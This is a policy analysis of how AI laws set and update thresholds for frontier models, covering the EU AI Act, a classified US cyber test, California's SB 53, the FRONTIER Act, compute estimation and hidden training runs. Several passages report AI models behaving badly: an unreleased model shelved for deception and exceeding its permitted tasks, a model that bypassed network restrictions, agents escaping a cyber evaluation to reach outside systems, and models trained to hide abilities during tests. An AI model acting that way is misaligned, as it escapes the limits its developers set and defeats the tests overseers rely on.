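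Preparation for a review began between September 2024 and June 2025, when the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (2025) coordinated outside experts who wrote six reports, including one on compute thresholds. In February 2026 the news service MLex obtained an internal list of the Commission's priorities for the year. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports that the list included a review of the compute threshold. Bertuzzi's *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (2026) reports that the Commission had moved the criteria for designating models, among other items, down the list, though it was uncertain whether this meant no action before 2027.

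Two months later the review had produced no commitment. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the figure and that tens of models would probably exceed it within months. By 27 July the Commission had not used its power to change the threshold, which was still the 10^25 set by the legislators. The Commission may have good reasons for waiting, since a new compute figure could soon be out of date too.

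Raising the threshold would also shift the burden of proof from developers to the Commission. At present, a developer with a 5 × 10^25 FLOP training run must show that its model is behind the leaders. If the Commission raised the threshold to 10^26, it would have to show that such a model has high-impact capabilities, or else designate it. A low threshold spares officials that work but leads to more notifications and more disputes over exceptions.

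### A classified test in the United States

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. As the law firm Ropes & Gray explains, the order gave a group of agencies led by the National Security Agency (NSA) 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. The group also had to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director makes the final decision after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA.

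Despite the word "frontier", a model qualifies under this test if it is good enough at cyber tasks, regardless of how it ranks against other models. The leading model overall would not qualify if it were poor at those tasks.

The difference between a fixed line and an indexed trigger grows with time. Epoch AI put Claude Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the cyber trend in April 2026. A line fixed at that model's level would have covered very few models that spring. If the trend continued, leading models in general would have reached the line by about November, and it would cover more models each month after that. An indexed trigger would keep covering only the models near the top. The NSA could raise its line as the leaders improve, which would make its test work much like an index, but outsiders could not tell because the line is secret.

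Coverage has modest legal consequences. Developers may ask the government whether a model in development qualifies. They may then give officials access for up to 30 days before giving other "trusted partners" early access. The order expressly rules out a mandatory licence or pre-release permit. Ropes & Gray expects that wide participation could still turn the voluntary process into an informal standard and put pressure on companies that stay out.

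The agencies were due to finish by 1 August. Forlini (2026) reports in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that on 4 August several companies that might take part in the framework, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft, reviewed the current draft in Washington. The White House had not published the draft and had no plans to, and Forlini could not establish whether the text was final.

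The government had already acted without published criteria. In June it put Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 under export controls, which effectively took them off the market until the company had strengthened their security. According to De Mooy's *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026), that shutdown lasted nineteen days, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 went through a two-week restricted release.

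### Secrecy and its critics

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, called the decision not to publish the framework "baffling" and criticized "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. The law firm Ropes & Gray objects that developers may not know beforehand whether a model meets the threshold, and that the public cannot comment on the criteria, though it usually can when federal agencies set standards. Foreign developers may also hesitate to submit a model to an American intelligence agency.

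De Mooy accepts pre-release review in principle and agrees that some technical details should stay classified. She wants the government to publish the categories of capability that trigger review, the standard of evidence and how the director decides. A developer should be able to predict before a training run ends whether its model will face review. If officials decide against the developer, it should get written reasons and be able to appeal to another authority.

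She bases her proposal on export control. For decades the US government published simple thresholds, such as the key length of encryption software or the performance of a chip, while keeping its own assessment methods classified. For AI, she suggests that officials publish a figure for compute or capability, update it over time, and use it as a first screen, followed by classified tests. This resembles Heim and Koessler's filter, except that secret tests replace the regulator's ordinary ones.

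The administration seems to have offered no detailed public defence. Forlini found it unclear whether the motive was national security, a wish to avoid outside input or something else. Still, there is a reasonable case for some secrecy. A good test of cyberattack ability may use real software weaknesses, or techniques that the NSA would not want others to learn. Developers who had the questions could also train a model on them, or train it to fail them, and the results would then mean little. Hobbhahn and his co-authors recommend hidden test sets for the same reason.

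These reasons for secrecy apply much more to the test questions than to the threshold. If the NSA announced that a model qualifies when it can break into a well-defended company network without human help, a developer might make its model worse at this, which would serve the purpose of the order. The developer might instead train the model to hide the ability during tests, but that is a reason to keep the questions secret and test thoroughly. Publishing the threshold might still reveal something about what American agencies consider difficult, so the NSA may accept only a vague public description.

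Secrecy also makes errors harder to correct. A company covered by mistake under a published rule can point to the figures and complain, but under the order neither the company nor the public can check the comparison. Nobody outside the process can see a mistaken exemption either. The argument for official judgement depends on somebody being able to hold the official to account. Congress and the courts could do this with access to classified material, but De Mooy finds no published duty to report even the number of models reviewed.

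### California's annual recommendations

California requires a department to review its definitions but leaves the decision to the legislature. Under SB 53, the California Department of Technology must recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether to change the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". Its review of "frontier model" should keep the term aimed at models at the frontier of AI development. The department therefore has to find a reference point for the frontier every year, but the threshold stays at 10^26 operations until legislators change it.

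The statute also lists what the department must consider. It should favour definitions that are simple to use, that outsiders can verify and that let developers know before training whether the law applies to them. It should also follow a federal definition where that fits the purpose of the state law. Scores are unavailable before training, and a place in a ranking depends on competitors, so a department that follows these instructions will probably recommend another compute figure, perhaps a higher one. It might choose differently if it gave more weight to the stated aim of tracking the frontier than to the practical criteria.

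The definition of a large developer also matters, because the strictest duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, includes the choice of companies among the early decisions that will shape how California manages these risks for years. It also describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later policy, so a first definition that proves wrong would be less of a failure than in a law meant to last.

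The drawback of this arrangement is delay. If the legislature adopts a January 2027 recommendation in that year's session, the new law would normally take effect in January 2028. If the largest training run keeps growing at its historical rate, it would be about four times as large by then.

### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act on 23 July 2026. The *FRONTIER Act* (US House of Representatives, 2026) defines a frontier model by the same 10^26-operation threshold as SB 53, counting operations used for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other substantial modifications. It sorts developers into tiers by money. The table lists the duties of each tier, based on the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office. Each tier also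 has the duties of the tiers above it in the table.

| Tier | Gross revenue over 36 months | AI development spending over 36 months | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | no minimum | no minimum | Report on each new model at release; report serious incidents |
| Large frontier developer | more than $50 million | at least $1 billion | Publish a risk framework; pay for an annual independent audit; register with the government |
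| Very large frontier developer | more than $5 billion | at least $10 billion | Submit to continuing assessment by a licensed verification organisation |

The sums include affiliates (companies under common control), and the calculation is redone on the first day of each month. Spending includes training, fine-tuning, security and evaluation. A company's accountants could therefore see a higher tier approaching months ahead, whereas nobody can foresee a company's place in a capability ranking that far in advance.

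Both conditions must hold, so a laboratory that spends heavily but earns little can avoid the stricter duties. Suppose an independent laboratory spends $12 billion over three years, keeps its strongest model for internal use and earns $30 million from a small product. It spends enough for the top tier but earns too little even for the middle one, so it has only the basic duties. Those include a report when it releases a model to others, but its strongest model triggers no report because it stays internal. A laboratory with the same spending but owned by a large technology company would fall in the top tier, because the parent's revenue counts.

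The Under Secretary for AI Security, an official in the Commerce Department, could raise the thresholds by regulation but not lower them. The new level should cover the models and developers whose activities present catastrophic risk and no others. The bill does not specify a margin between the thresholds and the leading model. The Under Secretary would review the thresholds at least every two years, publish the conclusion with reasons and give 180 days' notice before any increase took effect.

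The bill tells the Under Secretary to consider improvements in training methods, but these are usually a reason to lower a compute threshold. If the compute needed for a given performance still halves every eight months, as Epoch estimated in 2024, a capability that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take about 1.25 × 10^25 in two years. The Under Secretary could not extend the law to a model trained with that amount, however dangerous it was. The bill also lets the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, with a written finding, an expiry date and review by the courts. This power applies only to models above the compute threshold.

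The bill's future is uncertain. It went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee and, for part of its content, the Science Committee (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). In September Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote on a combined package in December, but called the process "frustratingly slow" (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). On 1 December Lau, Frame and colleagues relayed a Politico report that Trahan was rewriting the bill and might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not accepted the changes (*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Democrats had by then won majorities in both chambers for the Congress that meets in January. If the bill does not become law before the old Congress ends, it will lapse and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. The law firm Crowell & Moring sees support in both parties but considers the timing of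 any law uncertain under divided government (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026).

The July version of the federal bill would bar states from imposing their own duties on transparency, audits and incident reporting for catastrophic risk, which would leave little purpose for the annual review of definitions under California's SB 53. Trahan's revision would reportedly displace only weaker state laws.

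### A definition that changes or a figure that everyone knows

Maldonado, writing for the Center for Data Innovation, argues against writing any figure into a statute. The 10^26 threshold dates from the Biden administration's 2023 executive order, and no model on the market reached it until Grok 3 in February 2025. She cites Epoch's projection that about 30 notable models will exceed it by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The laws would then cover far more models than legislators intended, and states that amend their thresholds at different times could have conflicting definitions.

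She wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to maintain a "dynamic definition", in consultation with companies, based on capabilities relevant to the risks that the laws address. This is closer to the NSA's test than to Article 3(64), although she praises the EU's relative wording. She wants the definition to be tied to danger and also to keep the category small, but these aims can conflict. If many developers reached a dangerous capability, keeping the category small would mean exempting some of them, even though a definition tied to danger would have to cover them all.

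The government might also restrict what such a body can publish. De Mooy mentions reports that, days after the June order, the administration told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments. A body could hardly maintain a definition that companies must follow without publishing at least the definition.

Supporters' main argument for a known figure is legal certainty. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) quotes Obernolte promising developers "clear rules of the road". A company about to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a training run wants to know its duties first. The FRONTIER Act allows fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, which would be hard to justify if the company could not have known that the rule applied. A figure also limits favouritism, since officials can't quietly move it for one company.

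A fixed compute threshold gives companies some certainty, but less than its supporters suggest. A company with a training run of 9 × 10^25 FLOP still has to estimate its compute, decide which stages count and allow for an error that the Commission puts at up to 30%. It also can't know whether legislators will change the threshold next year. The threshold does, however, limit disputes to facts about the company's own model, which the company can document.

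The two positions can be partly combined, because a public body can change a figure on a fixed timetable. It could measure the frontier each January, announce the new threshold and apply it from July through the following June. Developers would get six months' notice and a threshold that stayed fixed for a year, as they would if the FRONTIER Act kept its notice period but had a shorter review cycle. Officials could depart from the formula to exclude an obvious outlier, as long as they gave reasons that a court could review.

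The drawback is that the figure would be six months old when it took effect and eighteen months old by the end of its year. If the largest run grows fourfold a year, it would be twice the January reading in July and eight times the January reading a year later. A line set one order of magnitude below the January frontier would then be between 20 and 80 times below the actual frontier. A drafter who wants an average margin of about a factor of ten could set the line only half an order of magnitude below the January frontier. The margin would then start at about 6 and end at about 25, if growth continued at the same rate.

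## Undisclosed and secret training runs

Officials can measure the frontier every January only if they can find out which models exist and how much compute was used to train them. Many developers no longer publish the figures needed for a compute index, so the largest training run may belong to a model that millions of people use but whose training compute nobody outside the company can determine. Other models never go on general sale, and the public learns about them late or not at all.

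### How much developers disclose

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores AI companies out of 100 on how much they publish about their main models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports an average of 40 for thirteen companies, down from 58 a year earlier. Training compute is one of the subjects on which the companies published least.

The scores fell partly because the 2025 edition uses new indicators and includes companies that earlier editions left out, among them xAI, which scored 14. But some companies also stopped disclosing information they had once given. AI21 Labs put its training compute at 6 × 10^23 FLOP in 2024 and gave no figure in 2025. Several developers had published a FLOP count for the first time in 2024, when the researchers began asking companies to submit reports, so companies that disclose compute in response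 to a voluntary request may not keep doing so.

An indexed trigger depends more on which companies disclose than on how many do. IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs have the three highest scores on the transparency index, but none of them has a model on Epoch AI's mid-2025 list of models above 10^25 FLOP. AI21's old training compute figure is about 800 times smaller than the estimate for Grok 4. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI are in a middle group that averages 36. Wan and colleagues suspect that the big companies want to avoid ranking very low but have little reason to aim for a high rank. The index covers only public information, so regulators may know more.

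According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose parameter counts, dataset sizes or training durations for several of their most resource-intensive models. The usual formulas for training compute need these figures. The formula 6 × P × D uses the parameter count (P) and dataset size (D), and the hardware method uses the training duration. The AI Index still charts rising training compute because outsiders can estimate the missing figures. An error of a factor of two hardly shows on a chart that spans many orders of magnitude, but it can decide whether a legal threshold covers a model.

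### Three ways to estimate a withheld figure

Most public compute estimates, including Stanford's, come from Epoch AI, which has three methods for models whose developers don't disclose a total. Epoch AI's *Estimation* explains that its staff prefer to calculate the number of operations from the model's size and training data, because this requires no guess about how busy the chips were. For "mixture of experts" models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, the count should include only the active parameters. The result is hard to dispute for a model with published details, such as Meta's Llama 3.1 405B.

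The hardware method works from chip time. OpenAI stated that its image model ImageGPT took roughly 2,500 chip-days on Nvidia's V100 chip, but not how efficiently the chips ran or in what number format. Epoch assumed 16-bit arithmetic, for which the chip's peak is 125 trillion operations per second, and 30% utilisation:

2,500 × 125 × 10^12 × 0.3 × 86,400 seconds = 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP

At 50%, the top of the range that Epoch considers typical for large runs, the estimate would be 1.35 × 10^22. An unknown number format can cause a larger error. For MedBERT, a small medical model, Epoch estimates that it could change the result fourfold.

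Reinforcement learning widens the range further, because the chips spend much of their time generating answers. Epoch AI assumes a utilisation of 15–35% for pre-training and 5–20% for reinforcement learning. If an outsider knows that a company used 100 million chip-hours on chips with a peak of 10^15 operations per second, but not how it divided them between the two stages, the total could be anywhere from 1.8 × 10^25 to 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP.

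When a developer discloses neither design nor hardware, Epoch AI can estimate a model's training compute from its benchmark scores. For each benchmark, Epoch fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute, using models whose compute is known. It then reads off the compute at which the curve reaches the unknown model's score, and takes the median over all the benchmarks. Epoch tested the method on the models with known compute, leaving each one out of the fitting in turn. The estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.0. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B took 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP to train, but the method gave 1.5 × 10^25. A regulator relying on that estimate would have wrongly placed the model above the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

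Epoch doesn't use the benchmark method for models that reason at length before answering, because part of their scores comes from compute spent at the time of use. That now rules out most leading models. The method also infers compute from capability, so it would overestimate the training compute of a distilled model with high scores. A regulatory trigger indexed to the largest training run would, if based on such estimates, really be indexed to benchmark scores with extra noise. Kumar and Manning's dataset is already affected, since it treats GPT-4o as the largest run of 2024 and Epoch estimated that model's compute from its benchmark scores.

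Epoch grades each estimate by how far off it might be. The 90% interval is threefold either way for "confident" estimates, tenfold for "likely" ones and 31-fold for "speculative" ones. Epoch gives GPT-4 as an example of a speculative estimate because the figure rests on second-hand reports about hardware and training time. A 31-fold interval around the GPT-4 estimate of 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP runs from about 7 × 10^23 to 6.5 × 10^26, so its upper end is above the central estimate for Grok 4. Epoch's list of large models gives the same GPT-4 figure a better grade, "low-precision", which shows that the grading is a judgement.

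Epoch's list has 33 models above 10^25 FLOP. Only nine have high-precision estimates, and none of the nine is from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Eight have no figure, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Epoch included them because of their performance and their developers' resources. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Epoch inferred a range of 1.1 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP, mainly from Anthropic's comment that training cost a few tens of millions of dollars. Another 22 models were probably below the threshold, but Epoch couldn't rule out that they had crossed it.

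### What a threefold error does to the line

Everything in a compute index depends on the figure for Grok 4. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used 246 million hours of Nvidia H100 chips, based on what it knows about Grok 3 and an assumption about how much xAI scaled up. It warns that xAI's public statements are "often vague". The table shows what would happen if the total of 5 × 10^26 FLOP were wrong by a factor of three, the interval that Epoch attaches to its best estimates. It applies a margin of one order of magnitude to Grok 4 and the 25 listed models that have figures, and counts models exactly at the threshold as covered.

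| What Grok 4 really took | Largest run (FLOP) | Correct line (FLOP) | Models the correct line covers, of 26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| As estimated | 5 × 10^26 | 5 × 10^25 | 7 |
| Three times more | 1.5 × 10^27 | 1.5 × 10^26 | 3 |
| Three times less, with Grok 3's figure right | 4.6 × 10^26 | 4.6 × 10^25 | 7 |
| Three times less, with Grok 3 also three times less | 1.7 × 10^26 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 18 |

Officials would not know which row was correct, so they would apply 5 × 10^25 in every case. If Grok 4 took three times more compute, they would regulate four models that the rule should exempt, including GPT-4.5. If the last row were correct, they would exempt eleven models that the rule should cover, including GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

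The third row shows that the next-largest run limits the error from an overestimate. If Grok 4 turns out to be smaller than estimated, Grok 3 becomes the reference point and the threshold hardly changes. There is no such limit for an underestimate. The protection against overestimates is also weaker than it looks, because Epoch derived one figure from the other, so both are likely to be wrong together.

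### Models the public could not use

Three cases from 2026 show strong models outside general release. The best-measured case is Claude Mythos Preview, which only selected organisations could use. But its seven-month lead on Epoch's cyber index is relative to the trend, not to the best model anyone could buy on the same day.

OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra was due to go on sale in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the company dropped the release because internal tests found more deceptive behaviour than in the previous model and a tendency to exceed its permitted tasks. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that the model had become better at completing complex tasks and that OpenAI planned to keep refining the underlying model. Neither article gives a score or a compute figure, so a regulator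 could not have placed the model on any of the scales in use. GPT-6.2 Astra followed within weeks, by November, and scored five points higher than GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis' index. If GPT-6.1 Astra's score was between theirs, leaving it out would have made a score-based reference point at most five points too low for a few weeks.

The third case is an unreleased OpenAI model that worked on mathematics. On 6 October, with its announcement *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026), the company published 722 manuscripts by this model, many with proofs that the software Lean can check. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026) notes OpenAI's warning that results without such proofs could contain errors. The manuscripts suggest a considerable gap between what the company had and what it sold, but they don't measure it. Measuring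 it would require giving GPT-6 Astra the same problems and the same amount of compute, and counting its successes.

The known cases are those that developers chose or had to reveal. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes another OpenAI model, which was still in training on 20 September when it bypassed its network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. The company reported the incident five days later and confirmed that the model was not GPT-6.1 Astra. So OpenAI had at least two unreleased models that month, and the public learned of this one because of the incident. Nobody can say how common undisclosed runs are, because those that cause no incident and are never announced can't be counted.

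### The arithmetic of a secret run

The largest known run used 5 × 10^26 FLOP, so a margin of one order of magnitude puts the line at 5 × 10^25. If a company has secretly trained a model with 5 × 10^27 FLOP, the true line is 5 × 10^26. Grok 4 is then exactly on the line, and every other model in the table, including Grok 3 at about 4.6 × 10^26, is below it and should no longer be covered.

Officials who know only the public figures will keep using a threshold of 5 × 10^25, which is ten times too low. Six models will therefore remain subject to duties that the rule, read literally, no longer places on them. Secrecy can only cause errors in this direction, because a hidden run can raise the true maximum but never lower it. A threshold that is too low costs money, but it is safer than one that is too high.

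The more serious problem is that nobody examines the secret model. It exceeds both the threshold based on public information and the one that would apply if the true state of the art were known, so correcting the reference point would not help. Officials can only apply a rule to a model they know exists. Measuring the reference point accurately and identifying every model to regulate are therefore separate problems, and secrecy interferes much more with the second.

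A tenfold gap between the largest known training run and the largest actual one could open without an elaborate secret project. Companies would only have to keep scaling at the usual pace and stop publishing figures, and the model responsible could already be on sale. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, or tenfold in about 17 months. In September 2026, the largest run Epoch knew of was still xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025. On the old trend, somebody would reach ten times its compute, or 5 × 10^27, around the end of 2026. The trend may have slowed, since GPT-5 probably took less compute than GPT-4.5.

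Delayed release alone has a smaller effect. If a developer withholds its largest model for six months while compute grows fivefold a year, the public maximum is too low by a factor of about 2.2, and the correct threshold is 1.1 × 10^26 instead of 5 × 10^25.

### Should an unreleased model set the line?

Unreleased models can do harm before anyone sells them. Digital Trends describes how OpenAI's agents escaped a cybersecurity evaluation and gained access to systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This is a reason to regulate such models, but not necessarily to let them move the threshold for everyone else. If they did, a company that trained an enormous model in private would perversely exempt its competitors' products from safety tests, even though those products had not changed.

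A rule could set its threshold using only released models, as the open-weight clause of the AI Diffusion Framework does, but apply its duties to any model above the threshold, released or not. Officials could then check the threshold against public evidence, and a secret training run could not raise it and so exempt other models. However, the threshold would by design be too low whenever the best models are unreleased, and the workload would be larger than Kumar and Manning forecast, because they counted only released models.

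Drafters who want to count internal models could index the line to the second-largest run instead of the largest. In the example, the second-largest known run is Grok 3's, which puts the line at 4.6 × 10^25. Adding the secret run makes Grok 4 second, and the line rises only to 5 × 10^25. One company with two secret runs would defeat this safeguard, so the rule would have to count only one run per developer. On Epoch's mid-2025 figures, that would make Claude Opus 4 second, at a speculative 1.5 × 10^26, and the line would fall to 1.5 × 10^25.

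### Confidential reports to a regulator

The most direct remedy is to make developers tell a public body what they are training. The closest precedent is the Biden administration's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023. As Heim and Koessler describe it, companies had to notify the government of ongoing or planned development of any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, explain how they protected its weights, and share the results of safety tests. Because the duty applied from the planning stage, it covered models that a company never meant to sell. The order also required reports on computing clusters above a certain capacity. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and the voluntary testing framework of June 2026 did not restore the duty to notify.

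The main reporting duty now in force, under the EU AI Act, applies to models headed for the market. A company that intends to use a model only internally could argue that Article 3(63) excludes the model. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, but the summaries don't have to include training compute. The release reports in the proposed FRONTIER Act would not cover models used only internally.

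A reporting duty used to set an indexed threshold needs a fixed threshold of its own. If developers had to report any run within a factor of ten of the largest, they would first need to know the size of the largest run, which competitors may be hiding. Executive Order 14110 avoided this problem by setting a fixed figure. A rule could, for example, require developers to report every run above 10^26 operations, and the regulator could then calculate the indexed threshold from the reports. The fixed figure would need occasional increases, but an outdated one would only lead to unnecessary reports.

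False reports are harder to deal with. A regulator whose only source is the number each company reports cannot tell whether that number is true. Heim and Koessler suggest checking with the companies that supply the chips.

### What cloud providers, chips and power can show

OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). They rent the rest from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle, which have to know how many chips each customer uses to bill them. A law could require these providers to report any customer whose use passes a set level. The US Commerce Department proposed a narrower version in January 2024, covering foreign customers who train large models on American clouds, but had not finalized it when Trump revoked the executive order behind it.

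Google and Meta are harder cases because they run their AI laboratories on their own chips, so a duty on cloud providers would leave them reporting on themselves. A customer can also divide its work among several providers, so that each sees only a part and the regulator has to add up the reports. Providers record chip-hours, and converting those to FLOP brings back the sevenfold uncertainty about utilisation unless the customer reveals what the chips were doing.

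Where no one has to report training runs, outsiders can try to work from the total number of chips. A run using ten times Grok 4's chip time would take about 2.46 billion H100-hours. The table shows how long such a run would occupy all of each leading developer's compute, based on Epoch's estimates for the end of 2025 in H100 equivalents.

| Developer | Compute, December 2025 (H100-equivalents) | 90% interval | Days for a 5 × 10^27 FLOP run |
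|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 59 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 65 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 86 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 103 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 167 |

No company could devote all its chips to one run, but any of the five could have completed this one by spreading the work over a longer period. Over a full year, the run would occupy about 280,000 of OpenAI's chips, or 16% of the total. Epoch's interval for that total is more than 900,000 chips wide, so the run would use fewer chips than the uncertainty in the estimate. Even a precise count of chips would not show what they were used for. About half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to serving customers, and most of its research compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs.

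Chip data are better for setting an upper limit on the size of a secret run. A run of 5 × 10^28 FLOP would have taken OpenAI's entire end-of-2025 capacity about 19 months, so a regulator could have dismissed a rumour of one at the time. But the limit rises quickly, as Epoch estimates that OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in each of 2024 and 2025.

The ceilings depend on scarce evidence. Of the five developers, only OpenAI has published its total capacity over time, measured in electrical power. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), Anthropic's figure rests mainly on a leaked memo from OpenAI to its investors. The memo put Anthropic's power capacity at about three-quarters of OpenAI's, while reports of Anthropic's cloud spending put it at about 42%. For OpenAI, estimates from spending and from power were close for the end of 2025, at 1.64 million and 1.74 million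 H100-equivalents, but about 30% apart for the end of 2024.

Electricity use is also an unreliable sign of a secret training run. Epoch estimates that training Grok 4 took 310 gigawatt-hours, so a run ten times larger would need about 3,100. The largest AI data centre that Epoch knows of, which Amazon built for Anthropic in Indiana, has a capacity of about 1.1 gigawatts and could use that much electricity in four months. Satellite images and building permits will reveal a site of that size, but they won't show whether it spent those months on one training run or on serving users.

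Most of the world's AI chips are probably outside these five companies. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* estimates that the leading developers together probably use less than half of the total. Some chips are also smuggled, and a report on smuggling to China, listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, has an upper estimate more than five times its lower one. A regulator with perfect information about American companies would still have this gap in its knowledge.

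### Audits and whistleblowers

An auditor inside a company can match the reported total against job logs, invoices and training records, which an outsider with chip data cannot do. Under Articles 91 and 92 of the AI Act, the Commission can already demand documents from the developer of a general-purpose model and evaluate the model, although these powers may not cover a model that Article 3(63) excludes. The proposed FRONTIER Act would require annual independent audits of large American developers. SB 53 doesn't require such audits. It relies on companies to disclose evidence and public bodies to verify it, as the Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify* describes.

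Audits work only on companies that the law already covers, and their scope must be clear. An auditor told to check the compute of released models could do so without ever opening the records of an internal model, so the audit would have to cover every training run above a certain size. Comparing the total compute of the reported runs with the cloud bill is a good check, because the company would have to attribute the compute used by any missing run to research or serving customers.

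Whistleblowing is the only remedy that could expose a run also hidden from auditors. SB 53 protects employees who work on critical safety risks when they report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the act, and Article 87 of the AI Act extends the EU's general whistleblower protection to reports of infringements. These protections depend on reporting duties, because an engineer who knows that a model took 5 × 10^27 FLOP has discovered no violation if no law required the company to report it. Where such a duty exists, the engineer's knowledge is evidence, and a company planning to conceal a run has to trust everyone who worked on it. A run of that size would cost about $4.9 billion, scaling up from Epoch's estimate for Grok 4, so accountants, data-centre staff and suppliers would also know something about it.

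### Developers' reasons for silence

OpenAI cited competition and safety as its reasons for leaving GPT-4's size, hardware and training compute out of the model's 2023 technical report. The competitive reason has some force, because a rival that knew the compute behind a strong model could estimate its cost and the efficiency of the training methods, then decide whether to copy the approach. However, compute reveals less than the training data or the model's design, and Meta, Nvidia and others have published enough for Epoch to calculate their models' training compute with high precision. Some rivals may also already know part of a developer's figure, since Anthropic rents chips from Google and from SpaceX, which owns the developer of Grok.

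The security argument is weaker for the total number of operations, which would tell someone trying to steal a model's weights little, though details of the site and cluster could help an attacker choose a target. Stanford HAI reported that Rishi Bommasani, one of the transparency index's creators, argued when it began that the disclosures it asks for should not help anyone misuse a model. The index also gives credit on some points to a company that explains why it is withholding information.

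Confidential reporting largely answers both objections, because the figure goes to officials, not competitors. But publishing an indexed threshold can still reveal the figure. If the regulator sets its public threshold at one-tenth of the largest run, anyone can multiply by ten to find the size of that run. A threshold of 5 × 10^26 operations would show that somebody has trained a model with 5 × 10^27, and few companies could have done so.

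Rounding would hide the exact size of the secret run. Suppose the regulator always rounds the line down to 1 or 3 times a power of ten before publishing it. The secret run would then produce a line of 3 × 10^26, and outsiders would learn only that the largest run was between 3 × 10^27 and 10^28. Grok 3 would stay covered, which is a small loss of accuracy. But the jump from a public line of 3 × 10^25 would still show that someone had made a large advance in secret. Taking the reference point from released models avoids that, provided the calculation also excludes their developers' confidential figures.

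Developers also have to trust the regulator to keep the figures safe. A record of the size and date of every large training run would be valuable to competitors and foreign intelligence services, and AI companies want to hire the staff who can understand it. Encryption, limited access and waiting periods before officials can join a developer would reduce the risk. These measures would do little to persuade a Chinese company to report to Washington, or an American one to report to Beijing, so each government's confidential figure for the largest run may still leave out the largest run in the other country.

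## Saturated benchmarks and scores that depend on how the test is run

Benchmark scores avoid part of the disclosure problem, because outsiders can test a released model themselves. But a test can become too easy to show which of the best models is stronger, and a model's score can depend heavily on how the testers run the test.

### A line that stops rising

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so near its ceiling that it no longer separates them. The formula that Hobbhahn and colleagues proposed for the Joint Research Centre (JRC) inherits this problem from its four tests. A model with perfect results on all of them scores

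2.60 + 3.27 + 2.30 + 1.98 − 5.25 = 4.90

and no future model can score higher. OpenAI's o3-mini, from early 2025, already scores 3.11 in the study's table. That is more than half of the way from the GPT-4o line at 0.99 to the ceiling.

Suppose a regulator uses the formula to cover every model within half a point of the leader. The leader scores 95% on MMLU-Pro, 96% on GPQA-diamond, 99% on MATH-level-5 and 98% on HumanEval. Its total is 4.58, so the threshold is 4.08. A year later a far more capable model appears, but it gains only one percentage point on each of the first two tests, so the threshold rises only to 4.14. A mid-ranking company then releases a model that scores 91%, 89%, 97% and 96% on the four tests. Its total is 4.16, so the rule covers it even if it is far less capable than the leader.

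The line in this example can never rise above 4.40. The indexed trigger has in effect become fixed, so it will cover more models every year, as a fixed compute threshold does. Removing the margin would not help, because several models would be almost tied at the top and one or two answers would decide which counted as the most advanced.

### When a test counts as saturated

Hobbhahn and his co-authors would drop a benchmark once the three most capable models are within one percentage point of its ceiling, which is normally 100%. To meet that threshold on GPQA-diamond, which has 198 questions, each of the three models would have to average fewer than two wrong answers.

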